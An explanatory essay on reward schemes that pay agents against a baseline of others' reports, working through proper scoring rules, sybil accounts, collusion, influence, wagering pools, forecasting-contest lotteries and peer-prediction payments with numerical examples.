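# Agents whose reward depends on reports they can influence

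## How an agent can shift the baseline it is paid against

Many schemes reward an agent, which may be a person, a firm or a computer program, by comparing it with other participants. Forecasting contests compare each entrant with the average entrant, some companies compare their chief executive's results with those of rival firms, and rankings of AI models compare each model with the others. The *baseline* is the number the agent is compared with, calculated from a population's reports or performance. An agent can beat the baseline by doing better work, but it can also do so by making the baseline worse, which the scheme's designer did not intend to reward.

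In symbols, the reward has the form

reward = f(r, B, x)

where r is the agent's own report, B is the baseline and x is the outcome, if there is one (whether it rained, who won the election). In a common version f is a subtraction: the agent receives a score for its own report, minus the average score of everybody else. Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting contests, ranked AI programs this way in the spring of 2026. The 173 programs forecast 297 questions, and the outside developers among the entrants competed for $50,000. The ranking used a "peer score", which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines as the difference between a forecaster's score and the average score of all other forecasters on the same question.

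### Why designers use a baseline

One reason to pay an agent against a baseline is to remove the effect of shared luck. A company's share price rises when the whole market rises, so a manager whose pay follows the share price is rewarded for market-wide good fortune. Ellingsen, Persson and Persson (2016) explain in *Popular information*, the Nobel Prize organisation's background to that year's economics prize, that the work of the laureate Bengt Holmström implies tying the manager's pay to the share price relative to those of similar firms. Forecasting questions similarly differ in difficulty, and Metaculus says the advantage of its peer score is that it makes forecasters who answered different questions roughly comparable.

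An organiser who pays each forecaster for accuracy alone cannot know the total cost in advance. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, proposed a method for surveys with a fixed budget, in which each forecaster is paid their own score minus the average score of the others. The payments sum to zero because each score is added once and then subtracted in equal shares from the other forecasters' payments. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, addressed the same problem for groups whose members put up all the money themselves.

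Sometimes the organiser can compare a report only with other reports. Nobody can look up the correct rating of a restaurant, for example, so some schemes pay people according to how their answers relate to other people's.

Gibbons and Murphy's *Relative Performance Evaluation for Chief Executive Officers* (1990) lists several side effects of paying people relative to their co-workers: incentives to sabotage co-workers, to collude with them and slack off together, and to apply for jobs where the co-workers are inept. Taking such a job changes the applicant's baseline without changing anyone's performance.

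### Rules that reward an honest forecast

Even without a baseline, rewarding forecasts takes some care. If the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, exaggerating can raise the average score. Metaculus gives the example of a fair die. Someone who gives the true chance of a six, about 17%, averages 0.72, while someone who says 5% averages 0.80.

A *proper scoring rule* removes this temptation. It pays for a probability forecast after the outcome is known, and its expected payment is highest for an honest forecast; if every other forecast earns strictly less, the rule is strictly proper. Such rules began in meteorology, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), and economists later adopted them as a way to draw out people's beliefs. The best known is the quadratic rule, which goes back to a 1950 paper by Brier:

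score = 1 − (p − x)²

Here p is the forecast, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes that the probability is q can work out the expected score of any report p:

expected score = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

The middle term reflects how uncertain the event is, and the report doesn't change it. The last term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when p equals q. If the agent's belief is 0.8, an honest report has an expected score of 0.84, a report of 0.7 or 0.9 has 0.83, and a report of 0.5 has 0.75.

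A payment rule is *incentive compatible* if honest reporting is each agent's best strategy, given stated assumptions about the others. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that adding or subtracting any function of the other agents' reports and the outcome preserves this property. A baseline that the agent's report cannot change is a constant in the agent's calculation, so subtracting it does not change which report is best. The baseline can also be an average that includes the agent's own score, as in the scheme of Lambert and colleagues. With five equal stakes, this shrinks the agent's incentive to four fifths of its size without changing its direction.

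*Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) calls a rule for several experts proper when each expert does best by reporting honestly "no matter the reports" of the others. This definition is weaker than it sounds because, although it covers every set of reports the others might make, it treats each set as fixed while the expert's own report varies. It therefore doesn't cover cases where the others react to what the expert reports.

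Witkowski and colleagues loosened one part of the assumption. Older definitions treated the other reports as constants, which is odd when forecasters hold information about the same event. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, a rule multiplies an agent's quadratic score by a colleague's forecast, and the agent thinks the colleague always knows the answer. The agent earns nothing if the event doesn't happen, so it may as well report certainty that the event will happen. The same rule would be sound if the colleague's report were constant. They therefore require honesty to be best even when the other reports are correlated with the outcome. But their definition still compares the honest and the dishonest report against the same distribution of other reports, so it allows the others to know more than the agent but not to change their reports because of what the agent does.

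### A worked example

Suppose five forecasters report probabilities for one event, and each receives a quadratic score minus the average score of the other four. One of them, the agent, believes the probability is 0.8 and reports it. The other four would report 0.7, but before the deadline the agent misleads two of them, perhaps with a false rumour, and those two report 0.5 instead.

| | Event happens | Event fails | Expected, at a belief of 0.8 |
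|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Baseline, all four at 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Agent's pay | 0.05 | −0.15 | **0.01** |
| Baseline, two of the four at 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Agent's pay | 0.13 | −0.27 | **0.05** |

The agent's expected pay is five times what it was, although its forecast is no better. However, the agent now risks losing 0.27 instead of 0.15 if the event does not happen.

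The formula for the expected score shows why the temptation is so strong. The uncertainty of the event cancels out of the subtraction, leaving

expected pay = average squared error of the others − own squared error

with the errors measured from the agent's belief. An honest agent has already brought its own error to zero. Any further gain has to come from the errors of other people.

Under the same equation, the agent earns less if it helps its rivals. If it explained its reasons so well that all four rivals moved to 0.8, its expected pay would fall from 0.01 to zero.

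So far the agent has lied in a rumour and told the truth in its scored report. If the others can see that report before making their own, the agent may lie there too. Suppose each of the four starts at 0.7 and moves halfway towards whatever the agent posts. If the agent honestly posts 0.8, they move to 0.75 and its expected pay is 0.0025. If it posts 0.76, they move only to 0.73. The agent then loses 0.0016 for its own inaccuracy but gains 0.0049 for theirs, which leaves 0.0033. The amounts are tiny, but honesty is no longer the best strategy even though the scoring rule is strictly proper.

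### Sybils, collusion and influence

An agent can move a baseline through three channels, and a defence against one of them may do nothing about another.

A *sybil* is an extra identity created by someone who already participates under another one. This channel works only if identities are cheap. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, observe that the usual theory of payment rules implicitly treats a new identity as infinitely expensive. They consider a reward of 10 split equally among all identities, three of which belong to other people. Each identity costs 0.1 to create, so a player nets 2.4 with one identity and 3.8 with two. Extending their arithmetic shows that the player does best with fourteen identities, which net about 6.8. A second identity is profitable as long as each identity costs less than 1.5.

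In the example of the five forecasters, suppose that the agent opens a second account and enters its honest 0.8 there as well. Each account has an expected pay of 0.008, so the agent makes 0.016 instead of 0.01. It could also use the second account to lower the baseline. If that account reports 0.2, the first account's expected pay rises to 0.08, while the second loses about 0.35. The agent loses overall unless it can abandon the losing account. Many contests allow this because they award prizes but never collect debts. In Metaculus tournaments, a forecaster whose peer scores add up to less than zero gets no prize. Such contests have to police identities directly. Metaculus disqualifies anyone who enters a competition more than once, whether through extra email addresses, identities or devices, and its *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, a contest between AI programs, set a limit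 of one prize-eligible program per user. Lambert and colleagues' scheme instead requires every identity to carry part of its owner's stake, and splitting a stake between accounts with the same report doesn't change anyone's total.

In *collusion*, several separate participants coordinate their reports to raise their joint reward. They need a way to agree, and usually a way to share the proceeds. Suppose the agent has no rumour to spread and instead asks two of its rivals to report 0.5 as a favour. It gains 0.04 as before, but by its own reckoning each rival loses 0.06, so it cannot compensate them out of its gain. Colluders therefore need reports that raise the group's total reward, and such reports exist under many rules. When the reports never lower the total and raise it under at least one outcome, researchers call this arbitrage.

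*Influence* means changing what independent participants report, or how well they perform, without controlling them. It works only if those participants see what the agent says or does. The agent does not have to pay anyone off, because the people it misleads bear the loss themselves. An investigator may find little in the accounts, because every participant is a real and separate person, and the misled ones sincerely believe what they report. A ban on duplicate accounts therefore does not prevent influence, but hiding participants' forecasts and comments from one another helps. For the first of its contests between AI programs, in 2024, Metaculus' *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* promised that open questions would show no community forecast, and the rules had Metaculus publish the programs' comments only after a question closed. In its other tournaments, Metaculus often hides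 the community forecast for an initial period. It does so to stop people from copying, but this also keeps the forecast from misleading anyone while it is hidden. The drawback is that forecasters also learn nothing from one another during that time, and no website can stop them from talking elsewhere.

### Moving the outcome instead

None of this changes the outcome, x. Lambert and colleagues, like most of this literature, assume that participants have beliefs about the outcome's probability distribution but can't influence it. In practice, they sometimes can. If the agent in the example could make the event happen, it would report 1, cause the event and get the maximum score of 1. With the others reporting 0.7, its pay would be 0.09, more than it got by misleading them.

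That kind of manipulation is different because it does not need a baseline. A lone forecaster under the quadratic rule would have the same motive, since it would raise their score from an expected 0.84 to a certain 1, and the forecast would turn out to be right. To prevent it, the organiser has to choose events that the participants cannot affect, or keep the rewards smaller than the cost of affecting them. Hiding the reports does not help.

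The distinction is harder to draw when the outcome itself consists of reports or trades. A loan contract may refer to an interest rate that banks announce, and a bet may pay according to a market price at a given minute or a vote on what happened. Anyone who changes those reports or trades can also change the settlement, the fixing of the outcome or price that determines what a contract pays.

The ten cases begin with rules for paying forecasters and survey respondents, where one can calculate how much an honest report earns. The next cases cover an interest rate, prediction markets and votes that settle bets. The last four concern AI systems, including open networks, public rankings and the training of language models. In training, the model itself may produce the reports that make up the baseline.

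## Forecasters paid relative to one another

Experts can gain by colluding even when each is paid only for their own report. In an example from Neyman and Roughgarden, three experts paid under the quadratic rule put the chance of rain at 40%, 50% and 90%. Honest reports earn them a total of 2.38 if it rains and 1.78 if it stays dry. If all three report 60%, they earn 2.52 or 1.92, which is 0.14 more in either case.

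The average of the three forecasts is 60%, and 0.14 is the sum of their squared distances from it (0.04, 0.01 and 0.09). The quadratic rule penalises squared error, and a group's total penalty splits into two parts:

total squared error = number of experts × (average − x)² + sum of squared distances from the average

The weather affects only the first part, and the experts remove the second part by all reporting the average. Their gain therefore carries no risk, and it grows with the square of their disagreement. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) calculates that two experts who believe 20% and 80% gain nine times as much as two who believe 40% and 60%.

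The experts must share the proceeds, because the one who believes 90% gives up 0.15 if it rains and the others have to make up the difference. They can agree that each will receive what an honest report would have earned, plus a third of the 0.14. No expert has to be persuaded by another's forecast. Chun and Shachter point out that a web portal could even combine the experts' reports without their knowledge and be sure of a profit.

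The organiser no longer learns that the experts disagreed or which of them was most accurate. The organiser also cannot work backwards from the reports to what each expert believed, because any shared figure between about 55% and 64% would have given these three a guaranteed profit.

Chun and Shachter proved that every strictly proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event has this weakness whenever the members of a group disagree. Each such rule corresponds to a bowl-shaped curve whose height at any probability is the expected score of an honest forecaster with that belief. Each report corresponds to the straight line that touches the curve at that probability, and the line's heights at 0 and 1 are the scores if the event doesn't happen and if it does. If the experts disagree, the average of their lines is a straight line that lies below the curve everywhere. Moving this line up until it touches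 the curve raises it at both 0 and 1, so the group scores more under either outcome if every expert reports the probability where it touches. Under the quadratic rule, that probability is the simple average of their honest reports, but other rules may put it elsewhere.

Paying experts relative to one another helps only a little. If each receives their own score minus the average score of the others, the payments sum to zero, so the whole group can't gain by colluding. But Chun and Shachter showed that any smaller coalition of at least two still can. If two outsiders join the three rain forecasters, the three can still gain 0.07 by colluding, which comes out of the outsiders' payments.

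### Fake accounts in a wagering pool

A single person with several accounts is a kind of coalition too, although one without disagreements. In the earlier example of five forecasters, a second honest account was profitable because the agent could double its bet simply by signing up again. Lambert and colleagues prevent this by making everyone put down a stake along with their forecast. Once the outcome is known, each account receives

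profit = stake × (own score − stake-weighted average score of the whole pool)

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so nobody can lose more than their stake, and nobody can win more than that either.

Suppose one person's accounts hold stakes of A in total and have a stake-weighted average score of S, while everyone else holds B and averages T. The average for the pool is (A·S + B·T)/(A + B). Subtracting this from S and multiplying by A gives the person's joint profit:

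joint profit = AB/(A + B) × (S − T)

The person's total payoff doesn't depend on the number of accounts, so splitting a stake gains nothing. A deliberately bad account lowers the pool's average, which helps the person's good account, but it also lowers S and leaves T unchanged, so the person loses overall. The best plan is to report honestly from every account, which is the same as having one.

This protection depends on the organiser taking the losers' stakes. Suppose an agent believes the probability is 0.8 and stakes 1 from each of two accounts. Four other people each stake 1 and report 0.7. The agent reports 0.8 from one account and 0.2 from the other.

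| Agent's profit | Event happens | Event fails | Expected, at a belief of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account reporting 0.8 | 0.13 | −0.20 | 0.07 |
| Account reporting 0.2 | −0.47 | 0.40 | −0.29 |
| Both, losses collected | −0.33 | 0.20 | **−0.23** |
| Both, losses written off | 0.13 | 0.40 | **0.19** |
| Two honest accounts, losses collected | 0.07 | −0.20 | **0.01** |
| Two honest accounts, losses written off | 0.07 | 0.00 | **0.05** |

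If the organiser never collects losses, the agent always has one winning account and abandons the other. Reporting 1 from one account and 0 from the other would raise its expected profit to 0.28, even if it knew nothing about the event. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) likewise warns that a scheme in which nobody can lose encourages sybils (multiple accounts run by one participant) and rewards even misinformed experts.

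Lambert and colleagues also proved in their 2008 paper that, among pools with smooth payouts, essentially only this type has all five of these properties: the books balance, identities don't affect payouts, honest reporting is the best strategy, players gain nothing by splitting their accounts, and a change of report that helps one player in expectation never helps another. An organiser who wants something more, such as the chance for players to win several times their stake, has to give up one of the five.

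The same paper goes too far in claiming that a group also maximises its expected total only when every member is honest. This is true if the members share one belief. If they disagree, they can all report a suitable average, which raises S under every outcome and leaves T unchanged. The three rain forecasters, each staking 1 in a pool with two others, would gain 0.056 this way. So although the pool stops one person from profiting by posing as several, people who disagree can still profit by coordinating their reports.

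### Profit without an opinion

A single bettor can also exploit disagreement. Chen, Devanur and colleagues observed in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that anyone who reports the stake-weighted average of the other forecasts in a quadratic pool makes a sure profit, unless the others all agree. Suppose a fourth person joins the three rain forecasters, everyone stakes 1, and the newcomer reports the others' average forecast, 60%. Whether or not it rains, the newcomer's score beats the other three's average score by about 0.047, and the pool pays the newcomer three quarters of that, about 0.035.

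This is consistent with the result that honesty is best. A newcomer who believed 80% would expect to earn more by reporting it, but would risk a loss. In a pool where everyone reports at once, the newcomer cannot see the forecasts being averaged. The trick becomes practical if reports leak, or if past behaviour makes them easy to guess.

Chen and colleagues removed the arbitrage opportunity by changing the baseline. Their pool compares each bettor's score with the score that the average of the others' forecasts would have earned, instead of the average of the others' scores. The newcomer who copies the average now gets zero. With only the original three in the pool, the organiser collects 0.07 whatever the weather, money that an arbitrageur could otherwise have taken. The new pool is still sybil-proof.

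The new baseline changes whom a bettor wants to mislead. A bettor's expected profit is now proportional to the squared error of the others' *average*, so it is zero when their individual mistakes cancel out. In an example from Chen and colleagues, three bettors with equal stakes report 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and the middle one, who believes 0.4, expects no profit. If the first bettor moves to 0.4, the rivals' average rises to 0.55 and the middle bettor expects a profit. A bettor can therefore profit from correcting one rival, provided that the other stays wrong.

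Forecasters can still profit from coordinating their reports after this fix. For example, if two of three bettors with equal stakes believe the probabilities are 40% and 60%, they gain a combined 0.01 by both reporting 50%, whatever the outcome.

### A rule that colluders cannot beat for certain

Chun and Shachter doubted that any strictly proper rule could rule out collusive arbitrage. Ten years later, Neyman and Roughgarden found a family of rules that does. For m experts and a yes-or-no event, each expert receives

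pay = Q(own report) − (m − 1)² × Q(average report of the others) + α × q

Q is the quadratic score with a doubled penalty, 1 − 2(p − x)², and q is the average probability the others gave to the outcome that occurred. The constant α must be negative or at least 4(m − 1)². An expert's own report appears only in the first term, so an expert acting alone still does best by reporting honestly.

For the proof, suppose the members of a coalition move their reports closer together without changing their average. Under the ordinary quadratic rule, this produces the free gain. Here, each member is also compared with the average of the other m − 1 experts. That average moves in the opposite direction by 1/(m − 1) of the member's own change. After squaring, this effect is (m − 1)² times too small to cancel the gain, but the formula's multiplier increases it by exactly that factor. The coalition's total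 pay therefore depends only on the average of its members' reports.

It remains to show that changing the average always lowers the coalition's total pay under some outcome. When α is in the permitted range, giving an outcome more probability always raises the total under that outcome if α is large and positive, and always lowers it if α is negative. Giving more probability to rain means giving less to dry weather, so a change that raises the total under one outcome must lower it under the other, and there is no arbitrage.

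The theorem allows either sign, but the choice of α matters a great deal to an expert who can influence the others. The part of the expert's pay that depends on them is

2(m − 1)²(1 − q)² + αq − (m − 1)²

and its slope, as q increases, is α − 4(m − 1)²(1 − q). If α is negative, the slope is negative for every q, and the expert earns more when the others gave less probability to what happened. If α is at least 4(m − 1)², the slope is never negative, and the expert earns more when they gave it more. The two ranges that exclude arbitrage are also the two in which the sign of this effect never changes.

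Suppose one of five experts believes the probability is 0.8, while the other four average 0.7. With α = −1, misleading the others until they average 0.5 raises this expert's expected pay by 2.68. With α = 64, bringing them up to 0.8 raises it by 3.52. Correcting an error of 0.1 in the expert's own report would raise it by 0.02. The large multiplier that prevents collusion therefore makes influence more valuable than accuracy. If the others can see the expert's report before making their own, the expert has a strong reason to distort it.

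Even a large positive α only roughly rewards the expert for informing the others. The term αq is linear in the others' probabilities, like the improper rule in the die example, so the expert gains still more if they become overconfident. Persuading them that the event is certain would raise the expert's expected pay by 12.48. An expert who thinks the event is a coin toss gains if the others become confident in either direction. An organiser who uses this rule should therefore collect the reports in secret, although a positive α at least rewards pushing the others towards the more likely outcome.

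Neyman and Roughgarden left open the harder problem of what they call expected arbitrage, in which a coalition may accept some risk because every member, judging by their own belief, expects the group's total to rise. Their own rule permits this when there are more than two experts. Suppose five experts all think there is a 50% chance of rain, and α is −1. If they all report that rain is certain, then compared with reporting honestly, each loses 8 if it rains and gains 23 if it doesn't, an expected gain of 7.5.

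Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, proposed to solve this by pairing experts at random after they report. Each expert receives their own quadratic score minus their partner's. A pair's payments sum to zero, so two colluders who are paired with each other gain nothing. But they may well be paired with outsiders. In that case, if they believe 40% and 60% and both report 50%, their total is 0.02 higher than if they had reported honestly, whatever the outcome. They can therefore gain by colluding without risking a loss. Averaged over all pairings, an expert's pay is their score minus the average of the others' scores, the rule that Chun and Shachter had already shown to be open to coalitions. Edwards' proof compares what each expert earns individually and doesn't cover colluders who pool their winnings, so the question as Neyman and Roughgarden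 posed it remains open.

### Contests with a single prize

Most real forecasting contests rank the entrants and give a prize to the winner, rather than paying each entrant according to their score. This is cheaper to administer and attracts more publicity. To earn anything, an entrant must then beat the best score among their rivals, and finishing a close second earns no more than finishing last.

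This encourages extreme forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters, one who thinks an event has a probability of 0.8 and one who thinks 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster thinks has a 20% chance. By reporting anything above 0.9, the first would win whenever the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives a starker example. The true probability is 0.5, and Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice can win only by reporting 0 or 1, even though she is by far the best forecaster.

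Entrants do act on this. Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, holds one every year on predicting the results of American college basketball games. The 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, told Kaggle that he built one model of the games and another of what competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that honesty can fail to be the best plan even over many events, contrary to the common belief that luck evens out. In its counterexample, one forecaster knows the bias of every coin and the rest know nothing. If each coin has a 90% chance of landing on its likelier side and the rivals always report 50%, the informed forecaster who honestly reports 90% beats them when more than 70% of the coins land as expected. Reporting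 70% instead lowers that threshold to 60%. This sacrifices some average score to protect the lead, and adding more coins does not make honesty the better plan.

Monroe and colleagues also found that two closely matched rivals will report nearly what they believe, as is commonly believed, if each is unsure enough of the other's forecasts and of the outcomes. The researchers expect the temptation to exaggerate to return when there are more than two good forecasters, since each must then beat the luckiest of the others. They suggest showing less on the leaderboard during a contest, so that entrants don't know whether they are far ahead or far behind.

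Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest without an element of chance can make honesty strictly best. With the rivals' reports fixed, a single yes-or-no event allows only four possibilities for an entrant: to win always, never, only if the event happens, or only if it fails. The entrant has infinitely many possible reports, so many of them must be equally good. Their remedy is a lottery. With n entrants and one event, each wins the prize with probability

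chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

Entrants now maximize their chance of winning by maximizing their expected score, so honesty is optimal again. Alice would win about 39% of the time, and Bob and Charlie about 31% each. The best forecaster is the most likely to win, but not by much. With n entrants, nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, which is small when n is large.

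For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues run one lottery per event, each worth a point, and give the prize to whoever collects the most points. Honest reporting is still the best strategy if forecasters regard the events as independent. However, the contest needs many events before the most skilled forecaster reliably wins. Even a perfect forecaster among 100 hopeless ones wins only about one point in fifty, and one of the others may win more by luck. Frongillo and colleagues showed that the number of events has to grow in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of forecasters, whereas picking the highest score would need only about log n events if everyone were honest. The 2017 basketball contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 events.

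Frongillo and colleagues achieved the lower figure by requiring only approximate honesty. Their mechanism uses a standard machine-learning method to choose the winner at random, so that a small change in a report has only a small effect on anyone's chances. If a report differs from the forecaster's belief by more than a set margin, some other report would give that forecaster a better chance of winning, whatever the rivals do. The number of events needed is proportional to log n, as it would be if everyone were honest.

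The one-event lottery restores the incentive to report honestly for a person with one entry, but it lacks the wagering pool's protection against sybils. Every entry starts with a 1/n chance of the prize, and there is no stake to divide among accounts. In the five-forecaster example, the agent who honestly reports 0.8 against four rivals at 0.7 has a 20.2% chance of winning. A second account with the same forecast raises the agent's total chance to 33.6%, far more than any improvement in accuracy could.

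## Paying people when their answers match other people's

The rules in the last section can only be applied once it is known whether an event happened. When the organiser has no outcome that is easy to check, as with restaurant reviews, marks for student essays or labels on photographs, they can instead use *peer prediction*, which pays for a report according to how it relates to other people's reports.

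In the simplest version, a grader earns 1 for giving the same answer as a second grader about the same item, and nothing otherwise. (Some votes that settle bets pay this way, and researchers have tried refined versions on language models.) Suppose that 80% of items are good, and that a grader who looks at an item sees its true quality 90% of the time. Two honest graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

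agreement = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A grader who thinks an item is good sees an 88% chance that the other grader will also call it good. One who thinks it is bad sees a 65% chance that the other will also call it bad. In both cases, the honest answer is more likely to match, provided that the other grader is honest too. Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither grader gains by changing strategy alone. This is a weaker guarantee than that of a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster does best by being honest whatever others report.

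Even this guarantee fails when one answer is much more common than the other. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of an eBay seller with an excellent record. A buyer who has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to be happy, and will hide the complaint if they want their answers to match.

Miller and colleagues' remedy is to treat each rater's report as a forecast of another rater's report. The organiser must know how common good products are and how reliable raters are. From one rater's report, the organiser calculates the probability that another rater will report a good experience, and pays the first rater for that forecast under a proper scoring rule. In their example, this probability is 71% after a good report and 54% after a bad one. If raters were paid only for matching, a rater who had a bad experience would report a good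 one, because the other rater would still be more likely than not to report a good one. Under the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what occurred, the same rater expects to score −0.69 by telling the truth and −0.75 by lying. The organiser can add a constant to make the payments positive, and multiply them until they make up for the effort of forming an opinion.

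The first rater is scored against the second rater's report, as the forecasters were scored against the weather, but a report is much easier to influence. Miller and colleagues also describe a version in which raters report in turn, can see the earlier reports, and are each scored against the next rater's report. Miller and colleagues assume that these reports don't change what later raters experience. If a glowing review puts the next customer in a better mood, the first reviewer's implied forecast of the next review is more likely to come true. An agent here gains by making other people agree with it, rather than by making them wrong as in the forecasting pools.

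### The same answer from everyone

If all the graders call every item good without looking, they agree 100% of the time instead of 82%. This is an equilibrium too, since a grader who answered differently would match the others less often.

The scoring rule of Miller and colleagues still has this problem. In their example, raters who always report a good experience score −0.34 each, while honest raters average −0.63. Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, explain that when a rule for yes-or-no reports compares each report with only one other, at least one constant answer pays better than honesty. In their example, customers reviewing a plumber earn $1.54 for a positive review that matches another customer's, $2.62 for a negative review that matches, and nothing for a mismatch. Honest customers average about $1.40. They would earn more if they all praised the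 plumber, and more still if they all complained, even though three quarters of them were satisfied.

*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) showed that, on a yes-or-no question, a careful choice of scoring rule and a small change to the payments can generally make honesty pay more than any other equilibrium. Like the method of Miller and colleagues, this one requires an organiser who already knows how people's experiences are related.

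### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Graders usually judge many items. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) uses this to distinguish real agreement about an item from agreement that would occur whatever the item. In the simplest form of its rule, a grader earns 1 if their answer matches another grader's answer on the same item, but loses 1 if it matches the other grader's answer on an unrelated item.

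expected pay = agreement on the same item − agreement on unrelated items

Honest graders in the example call 74% of items good, so their answers on two unrelated items match with probability 0.74² + 0.26², or about 0.615.

| What all graders do | Agreement, same item | Agreement, unrelated items | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.82 | 0.615 | **0.205** |
| Always answer "good" | 1 | 1 | **0** |
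| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0** |
| Report the opposite of what they see | 0.82 | 0.615 | **0.205** |
| Follow an irrelevant feature of half the items | 1 | 0.5 | **0.5** |

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more. This holds even if graders differ in ability and change their strategy from item to item, and the organiser needs to know very little about how common good items are. Kong and colleagues point out that one dishonest equilibrium, in which everybody reports the opposite of their true assessment, pays just as much.

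Dasgupta and Ghosh also showed that if each item has even a small chance of going to someone who will judge it honestly, honest work is essentially the only equilibrium left. The organiser needn't know who the trustworthy graders are. A lone honest grader among people who always answer "good" earns an average of 0, the same as they do, so even a slight chance of an honest partner makes honest grading earn more.

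The proofs assume that graders can respond only to their own impression of an item's quality. But graders could agree to call an essay good if its first word begins with a letter in the first half of the alphabet, which they can check without reading the rest. If this rule splits the essays evenly, graders always match on the same essay and match half the time on different ones. They earn 0.5, well over twice the reward for honesty.

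Even honest graders who never made a mistake would not close the gap. They would earn only 0.32, because with 80% of items good they would agree by chance 68% of the time. Graders who all base their reports on a feature found in a fraction s of the items earn 2s(1 − s). This is more than the example's imperfect honest graders earn when s is between about 12% and 88%.

### Checks against known answers

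Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argued that peer prediction can do worse than a much simpler scheme. With some probability, the organiser checks a grader's answer against that of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, and pays for agreement. If there is no check, the grader gets a fixed payment. They proved that this scheme gives stronger guarantees than a large class of peer-prediction rules and needs fewer checks.

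In the essay example, suppose everyone follows the first-word convention. The organiser checks some essays, paying 1 for a correct answer, and applies the many-task rule to the rest. A grader who switches to honest work is right on 90% of the checked essays instead of 50%, an average gain of 0.4 on each. The grader loses an average of 0.5 on each unchecked essay, because honest answers now match the others' only by chance. Switching therefore pays only if the organiser checks more than five ninths of the essays. If the organiser instead makes a fixed payment for the unchecked essays, switching doesn't reduce the grader's reward on them, so even rare checks make honest work worthwhile if the bonus makes up for the effort of reading.

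Dasgupta and Ghosh had earlier dismissed random checks as "very wasteful of effort". They had a point, because a lazy grader who always answers "good" is right 80% of the time, and honest work raises that only to 90%. If reading an essay costs the grader ten cents' worth of effort and the organiser checks one essay in twenty, the bonus for a correct answer on a checked essay has to be at least $20 to make reading worthwhile. Honest graders would then earn about 90 cents per essay. But much of this waste comes from paying the same bonus for both kinds of correct answer. If spotting a bad essay earned four times as much as recognising a good one, 23 cents per essay would be enough.

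A better defence of peer prediction is that checking reports requires someone who knows the answer. Miller and colleagues designed their method for cases where no objective answer exists, only the product's owners know it, or it arrives too late to motivate anyone. Checks are possible in peer grading, because a teaching assistant can mark a few essays.

The result about trustworthy graders is of limited help here, because it applies to a convention that pays nothing. A small chance of an honest partner is enough to break up that kind of convention, but the first-word convention pays 0.5. Organisers can also make coordination harder by assigning items at random and setting short deadlines. This may stop graders from comparing impressions of an essay, but graders can still settle on a convention before they see any essays.

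### Which coalitions an organiser can deter

Jurca and Faltings looked for payments that would make collusion unprofitable. Because even an excellent plumber sometimes has a bad day, they treated unanimous praise as suspicious. Their rule requires at least four reports and pays a customer well when all but one of the other reports agree with the customer's own. If everyone else praises the plumber, a customer earns slightly more by complaining, so unanimous praise is no longer an equilibrium.

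What such payments can achieve depends on how well the colluders are organised.

| Who colludes | How they coordinate | What the best payments achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | All adopt one strategy in advance | Honesty is the only such equilibrium |
| Everyone | They assign different strategies in advance | Lying equilibria remain, but none makes every colluder better off |
| Everyone | They compare experiences before reporting | Honesty cannot be strictly best |
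| Up to half, in most cases | They assign different strategies but cannot share rewards | Honesty is best whatever the other colluders report |
| One person with all accounts but one | The owner keeps all the rewards | Honesty is best if the remaining reporter is honest |
| Everyone | They share the rewards | Nothing |

If customers compare experiences before reporting, no rule that pays them for matching answers can get them to report honestly. A customer who already knows what the others will report can work out which answer pays more, and that answer is the same whether the plumber did a good job or a bad one.

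In simulations of 5,000 random cases, Jurca and Faltings found that protecting against colluders who cannot share rewards costs almost nothing when they make up less than a third of the reporters. Above a third, the cost rises exponentially.

Colluders are harder to deter when they can share rewards, because those who gain from a lie can compensate those who lose. Jurca and Faltings think this mostly happens when one person controls several accounts, called sybils, and can share rewards without transferring money. To deter this, they set the payments so that the owner's total equals a proper score for predicting the one honest report. The owner then does best by reporting every experience truthfully, even if they control all the other accounts.

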